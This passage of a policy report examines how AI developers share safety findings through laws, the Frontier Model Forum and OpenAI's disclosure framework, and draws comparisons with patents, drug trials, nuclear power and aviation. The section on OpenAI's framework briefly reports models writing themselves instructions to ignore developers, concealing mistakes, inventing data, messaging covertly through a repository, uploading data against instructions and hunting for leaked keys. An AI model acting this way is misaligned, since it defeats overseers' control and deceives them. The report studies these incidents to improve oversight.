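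The employee must also reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The wiki would have been hard to fit under either condition, since nobody was in danger and the law did not clearly require a report. An employee might have had a stronger case by arguing that OpenAI had not followed its own published safety policy, because that is a violation.

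The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law is broader and covers employees in every industry. SB 53 preserves the right of other staff to use that law to report violations. But this right doesn't help much when no law requires a company to report a finding.

Under SB 53, protected employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not protect someone who warns a competitor or a journalist. The attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports once a year. Illinois has similar protections, which also cover reports to its emergency management agency. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

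Companies can offer more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns and other suspected misconduct early, even if they are unsure that it qualifies. But reports under such a policy go to managers, who may already know about the finding. The employees who reportedly told Reuters about the wiki did more to inform other developers than any official channel did.

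### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only established channel designed for sharing findings between major developers. Under the March 2025 agreement, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can share information about flaws that could compromise a model, including ways to bypass its safeguards; threats, such as attempts by outsiders to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously.

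These categories are broad enough to cover many of the findings of 2026. A company could report an escape from a test as evidence of dangerous autonomy, or a monitor's failure to catch an attack as a weakness. An error in training fits less clearly, though a company could call it a flaw that might compromise a model's safety.

The agreement also bars recipients from using the information to make a more capable product, though they can use it for purposes such as improving evaluations, safeguards, monitoring and their own security. This partly addresses the worry that safety findings help competitors catch up. The restriction is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a rival gets the best performance out of its model in a test can't forget it when working on something else.

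The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but describes none of them. The events of July suggest that the exchange was slow or incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, yet Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may have sent an earlier warning through the Forum that Anthropic did not act on, but there is no public sign of that. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's description of it includes no deadline for sharing a finding.

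Sharing is also limited by membership, since the six companies do not include xAI, the Chinese developers of the best open models, independent testing companies such as Irregular, or AISI. The Forum wants to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share with governments.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary exchanges because companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. It also warns against rules that would require a company to report to the state once it has messaged other members about an incident. This concern is reasonable, because in New York a message describing an accident could later be used as evidence that the company had known enough to report it. But the Forum represents companies that would have to comply with a broader duty, and the voluntary exchange it prefers did not visibly pass on the most useful warning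 of 2026.

### OpenAI's framework and the Paris Call

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misalignment, and it published them on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The case then goes on one of three tracks.

| Track | Deadline for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
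| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed number of days |

OpenAI says it will favour openness even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal, security or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

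The first six reports show that the framework can reveal near misses that no law covers. An unreleased model in the Astra family kept summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 in which it had written instructions to ignore developer messages. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Models used an internal software repository as a message board, and twice uploaded task data to public websites without asking the user. A group of agents shared a workbook through a public site despite instructions to use only local files. The sixth case was the model that searched for leaked access keys.

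A competitor can use such reports immediately to search its own models' summaries for instructions that no developer wrote, or to check whether agents that should be separate are communicating through a shared repository.

If an employee had flagged the wiki incident on 22 June, when the posts stopped, the six-day track would have led to disclosure by 30 June and the twelve-day track by about 9 July. Anthropic might then have started its search at least two weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI says the slowest track, which has no deadline, will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. OpenAI could have put this case on that track because the wiki belonged to a third party.

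OpenAI's staff decide which track a case belongs on and whether to disclose it, and outsiders cannot compare the published cases with the rejected ones. The company wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria. Until then, the framework depends on OpenAI's goodwill, although the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misled customers about its practices.

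On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could already alert one another through the Forum, so the Call may be most useful for bringing in governments and companies outside the Forum. Like the laws, the Call mainly covers serious incidents.

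### What competition law allows

Companies sometimes cite antitrust law as a reason not to cooperate on safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. American courts treat the most obvious violations, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh most other agreements' benefits against their harm to competition.

A company that tells a rival how a model escaped from a test is not fixing prices or limiting what anyone may sell. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects most safety collaborations to survive a legal challenge. Some sharing may already be protected by a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes. There is a good case that this exemption covers an account of the flaws OpenAI's agents exploited, but a weaker case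 that it covers a report that a training method had made a model harder to monitor.

The antitrust risk grows when companies agree on what to do about a finding, as in Alaga and Schuett's proposal for a joint pause after a failed test. A court could regard the pause as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently and limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

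The law therefore restricts binding promises to stop more than it restricts plain warnings, though such promises might prevent more accidents. Felstead suggests Congress could allow temporary pauses tied to specific safety triggers, with outside review.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter even lawful sharing. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they mostly tested released models, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance, but that takes effort and is of little use for an urgent warning.

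The uncertainty grew on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work need not wait for one.

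The suit is about slowing down, not incident reports, and a court may well reject the claim that public statements amount to an agreement. The suit could still make lawyers wary of any message that describes a hazard and adds that the company will delay its next model. A warning that covers only what happened, why, and how to check for it would be much safer. Antitrust law is a poor explanation for OpenAI's silence about the wiki, since publicly stating the facts would have involved no agreement with anyone.

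### Where each kind of finding ends up

| Finding | Where the law sends it | Voluntary route to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Incident with deaths or catastrophic damage | Governments; rivals receive yearly American totals | Public announcement, Forum, Paris Call |
| Serious cyberattack without injuries | European AI Office, but no American state under SB 53 or its copies | Public announcement, Forum, Paris Call |
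| Near miss | Usually nobody | Forum or OpenAI's framework |
| Failed safety technique | Usually nobody | Forum or published research |
| Bad result on catastrophic risk, released model | Rivals, in a public summary | Fuller safety documents |
| Bad result on catastrophic risk, internal model | State governments, in a confidential summary | Forum |
| Other bad evaluation result | Usually nobody | Forum or published research |

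Near misses and failed techniques are the findings most likely to prevent a later accident at low cost, but a developer can usually withhold them legally. If it does, a rival has to rely on leaks, shared suppliers or its own tests, so the findings can easily stay secret until the rival has run its trial. Serious incidents are harder to keep secret because their victims can speak publicly, as Hugging Face did.

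New York may be able to close part of the gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the responsible office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical incident and for plans to share that information. The office could require a developer to send competitors a short technical warning as soon as the developer knows the cause of a critical incident. Extending the rule to near misses would be harder, because companies could object that the legislature chose to make only critical incidents reportable.

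## What other industries show about sharing failures

A duty to warn rivals would prevent accidents only if rivals changed their plans in response. It could also backfire if developers that had to report bad results ran fewer tests. Nobody has measured either effect in AI, but economists have studied what happened when American law made inventors and drug companies publish more. There is less data from nuclear power and aviation, but each had a disaster that an earlier warning might have prevented.

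### Patents

Until 29 November 2000, the US patent office usually published an application only when it granted the patent, so an inventor could spend years on an idea that someone else had already filed. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, which took effect that day, the office publishes applications 18 months after filing by default.

*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) used patent examiners' rejections to test whether the law reduced duplicated work. An examiner who rejects a claim as obvious or not new names the earlier patent that blocks it. If early publication helps inventors avoid repeating others' work, patents filed just after the law took effect should block fewer later claims than patents filed just before.

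| Comparison | Fall in blocked claims |
|---|---|
| US-only patents filed in the month before and the month after the law took effect | 10–13% in the US, 5–10% in Europe |
| US and European applications for the same invention | 7% in Europe |
| US-only patents and patents also sought abroad | About 4% in the US, 3–4% in Europe |

The comparison with patents also sought abroad probably understates the law's effect. Foreign offices already published those applications after 18 months, so the law should hardly have affected them, yet those patents also blocked fewer claims afterwards.

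Inventors who did not want a foreign patent could opt out of early publication, and about 15% of them did. When Lück and colleagues matched these secret applications to similar ones from before the law, they found no significant change in blocked claims. This makes it more likely that publication caused the fall in blocked claims among published applications.

But a company could do the same work as a rival, read the rival's application and then avoid a blocked claim by leaving the overlapping claim out of its own application. In that case the law would have saved lawyers and examiners some time but prevented no wasted research. Lück and colleagues accept that this is possible.

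The result is mildly encouraging for AI. Disclosure reduced one sign of duplication, but only by about a tenth, and a frontier developer can't wait 18 months for a warning. Frontier developers are also far fewer than inventors and hire one another's staff, so they may already know more about each other's work and would then learn less from disclosure. But a repeated AI accident can hurt outsiders, while a duplicated invention mainly wastes the inventor's own money, so preventing even a tenth of such accidents could matter a lot.

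Patents also reward disclosure, because an inventor who publishes can get a temporary monopoly, whereas an AI developer that discloses an accident gets bad press. Even with that reward, the applications that inventors kept secret seem to have been particularly important. A voluntary scheme for AI could have the same weakness, with developers sharing minor findings and withholding those that rivals most need.

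### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

Real companies are much less responsive to bad news than the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model, which are assumed to stop work on a line of research as soon as they learn it is a dead end. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed about 10,600 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger looked at whether companies were more likely to abandon a project in the six months or so after a competitor announced it was dropping a related one.

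When a drug fails, companies developing other drugs for the same disease will face less competition for patients. But for any company whose drug acts on the same biological target, such as a particular enzyme, the failure suggests that the whole approach may not work.

| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same target | 109% higher |
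| Different disease, same target | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different target | No clear change on average |

In 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same target, citing that failure as the reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own.

Companies working on the same target might also fail at about the same time because each gets bad results of its own. To check this, Krieger looked only at younger projects, most of which had probably not finished their first phase II trial, and found effects of similar size. Companies with drugs already in phase III, the final stage before approval, did not respond to phase II failures. They already had plenty of evidence about their own drugs and presumably trusted it more.

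Companies abandoned only 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so a 109% rise means that about 5% of projects would end within six months of a close competitor's failure, instead of 2.4%. Krieger estimates that learning from one another led companies to end 129 more projects out of 2,550 than they otherwise would have, and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. The study doesn't show whether the companies that stopped were right to do so.

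This is some of the best available evidence on whether a rival would act differently if told, which is the hardest of the four conditions for blaming secrecy. It suggests that recipients act on a warning only if it closely matches what they are doing. A developer that runs hacking tests with a package server will probably take notice of an escape through a package server, but may do little about a general report that agents have misbehaved.

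AI developers might respond to warnings more often than drug companies do, because the warnings are usually easier to act on. Abandoning a drug can mean writing off tens of millions of dollars, while closing a hole in a test network may take an afternoon. But a drug company that ignores a competitor's failure mostly wastes its own money, whereas an AI developer that ignores a warning may cause an accident that harms others. AI developers also have less time to respond than drug companies, whose median project spends two and a half years in phase II.

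Drug development and AI are more alike in their number of competitors. The median drug project with a known target had five rivals working on the same target, about as many as there are leading AI developers. Krieger also found that companies with more such rivals tended to start weaker projects, which were about 24% more likely to be abandoned at any given time. A company risks less on a doubtful drug if it expects to learn from others' trials and stop early. AI developers that expect to be warned may likewise become more willing to start a risky trial.

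### Whether a reporting duty slows testing

In Krieger's data, companies had already announced their failures. A US rule that took effect in January 2017 required companies to post the results of many more trials, including those of drugs that regulators never approved. They generally had a year after completing a trial to post its results before they faced penalties.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, compared trials before and after the rule.

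| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phase II trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful phase II trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase II trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase I trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Average number of hospitals and other sites active two years into a phase II cancer trial | About 8 | Under 4 |

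The rule increased reporting, particularly of failed trials, though a quarter of those still went unreported after two years. But companies also slowed down. Cunningham and colleagues think the companies were waiting to learn from one another, which is the free-riding that Bolton and Harris predicted in theory.

Two findings support this explanation. Sponsors outside the industry, which have less to gain from timing their trials strategically, slowed down little or not at all, even though the share of results they reported within two years rose from 20% to about 60%. And after 2016, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but their results were not yet out.

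Still, most of the evidence compares one period with another, and the cost or difficulty of running trials may also have changed between them. The slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, after regulators had announced the rule but before it applied. Companies may have been preparing for it, or something else may already have been slowing them down. The pandemic probably delayed some trials that began in 2018 or 2019. But only about 15% of trials that began in 2017 finished within two years, compared with 20–25% of earlier ones, and the pandemic can't explain that drop because it started after the two years were up.

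The two drug studies suggest that the rule prevented only a little wasted research. Out of every 100 failed trials, companies now report about 15 more. If each of those reports reached one close competitor and raised the chance that it would stop its project within six months from 2.4% to 5%, about 0.4 more projects would stop. This estimate is crude because Krieger studied announcements that a project had ended, not posted trial results. But it shows how a large rise in reporting can change few decisions if most companies that receive the reports continue their projects anyway.

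The drug rule is a poor test of whether penalties discourage companies from looking for problems. Drug trials often fail without any wrongdoing, so a company has little to fear from finding that one failed, but an AI developer that finds a break-in in its old test logs may face lawsuits. The slower trials show only that companies may wait when they expect to read others' results.

Waiting for a rival's results could do more harm in AI than in the drug industry. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until it completes its trials, so delaying them also delays the sale. Most AI developers face no comparable requirement and can release a model without running a test. If they postpone a test to wait for a rival's results but don't postpone the release, the public gets a less tested model. A delay could be welcome when the trial itself is the main danger, as with some hacking tests.

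AI developers also have less to gain than drug companies from waiting for a rival's results, because those results may not apply to their own model, whereas trials of drugs with the same target test nearly the same idea.

### A warning that never left the office

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. A gauge that showed the water level rising seems to have misled the operators, and they interfered with the emergency water supply when the reactor needed it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the operators closed a backup valve about 20 minutes later, and no serious damage followed.

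Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak went on for more than two hours. If they had left the water running, the fuel would not have been damaged, even with the valve open. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

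At least three organisations had identified the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island, but none of their findings reached the plant's operators. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both investigated Davis-Besse. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could expose and damage the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had also analysed the problem and sent the results to the manufacturer and the NRC.

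Most of the evidence points to poor circulation of information rather than concealment. At Babcock & Wilcox, a senior engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, but the request got lost inside the company. The NRC, which had no product to protect, didn't warn anyone either. It collected large amounts of information from plants but had no systematic way to look for patterns in it.

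The manufacturer had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, which is harder to excuse. As a seller of reactors, it had an obvious motive to conceal faulty valves, but there is no proof that anyone at the company acted on it.

The Davis-Besse case suggests that reporting to a regulator isn't enough. The regulator knew about the incident and had 18 months to warn other plants. Under American AI laws, incident reports also go to government offices that aren't required to warn other developers. Somebody has to be responsible for reading each report, deciding who else is at risk and telling them what to do.

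The companies that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It collects accounts of accidents and near misses, works out what other plants should learn from them, and inspects how well each plant is run. Its inspection reports are confidential, which makes it easier for companies to be frank but harder for the public to judge the companies.

American nuclear plants have become much safer since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By then, their reactors had run for a combined total of just over 400 years, and a government-commissioned study from 1974 had implied that such an accident was likely within that time. At a rate of one per 400 years of operation, 100 reactors would have an accident like this about every four years, yet no American plant has had a comparable one since. The Institute can't take all the credit, because companies also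 retrained their operators and improved their control rooms, and the NRC tightened its rules.

Sharing was easier for nuclear companies than it would be for AI developers. Most sold electricity in their own region, so they competed for few customers. Many also had reactors of the same design, so a lesson from one plant applied directly to others. The warning still failed to spread, which suggests that removing the commercial motive for secrecy would not be enough to spread warnings among AI developers.

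The AI industry has fewer companies, so a warning is quicker to pass on. Some also use the same outside testers, who can pass warnings between them, as Babcock & Wilcox should have done and as Irregular did in July 2026. But AI developers can't take 18 months to organise a warning, because by then they will have replaced their models and many of their tests.

Nuclear companies also had a strong financial reason to learn from one another's failures. Estimates made soon after the accident put its cost at $1 billion to $1.9 billion, much of it for replacement power and plant repairs. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, did much of its damage to another company.

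### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and confusion over air traffic controllers' terms.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew nearly crashed in the same place, according to NASA's aviation reporting system, ASRS. The Flight Safety Foundation says the crew discovered the close call only after landing and reported it to United, which warned all its own pilots. No system existed for passing the warning on to TWA.

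The Flight 514 case comes closer to meeting the four conditions than any of the AI incidents of 2026. United had the finding, and TWA did not receive it in time. A TWA crew told about that approach would very probably have flown it differently. But United doesn't seem to have hidden anything. It warned the people it usually warned, and a routine way of telling other airlines might have saved the flight.

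The case and Davis-Besse can still make warnings seem more effective than they are. Investigators found the earlier near miss because a crash made them look for one. Nobody searches as hard for warnings that pilots read and ignored, or for near misses that would never have led to a crash.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of errors and hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA removes names and other identifying details, enters the accounts in a public database and alerts whoever can fix an urgent problem. One alert concerned a faulty autopilot gyroscope in a type of Boeing 747, and another concerned confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana.

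The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for the system but does not receive the raw reports. It originally planned to handle the reports itself, but concluded that people would report more freely to an agency with no power to punish them.

Pilots also get limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and pilots cannot use it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

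Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, so the system does get people to write about their mistakes. It is less clear how much of that is due to immunity. Some pilots would report anyway, and the number of reports can rise because more flights go wrong or because more pilots know about the system, so it also can't show whether flying has become safer.

The number of accidents the system has prevented is even harder to estimate. As the Flight Safety Foundation notes, the crash of Flight 514 also prompted calls for equipment that warns pilots of approaching terrain and for changes in how controllers communicate. Those measures could explain any later fall in crashes of this kind. The case for confidential reporting therefore rests mostly on individual hazards that were fixed after someone reported them.

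Much of the design could work for AI. An engineer who finds that a test server is connected to the internet could tell a neutral body, which would check the account and alert other developers without naming the company. Shared software and shared testers would, like the Virginia mountain, pose the same hazard to everyone who uses them. A problem in one company's training method would be harder to turn into a useful alert, because other companies train their models differently.

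Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have made any given mistake but there are only a few frontier developers. Airlines also compete mainly on fares, routes and service, so an airline reveals less to rivals by warning them about a mountain than an AI developer might by describing an accident.

The immunity offered to pilots who report failures would need the most change to work for AI. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. AI engineers have no licence, but they can lose their jobs, and their employers fear lawsuits and bad publicity. An AI version would have to protect staff from dismissal and limit how courts could use the reports. Pilots also have another reason to take warnings seriously, because they are on board when an aircraft crashes.
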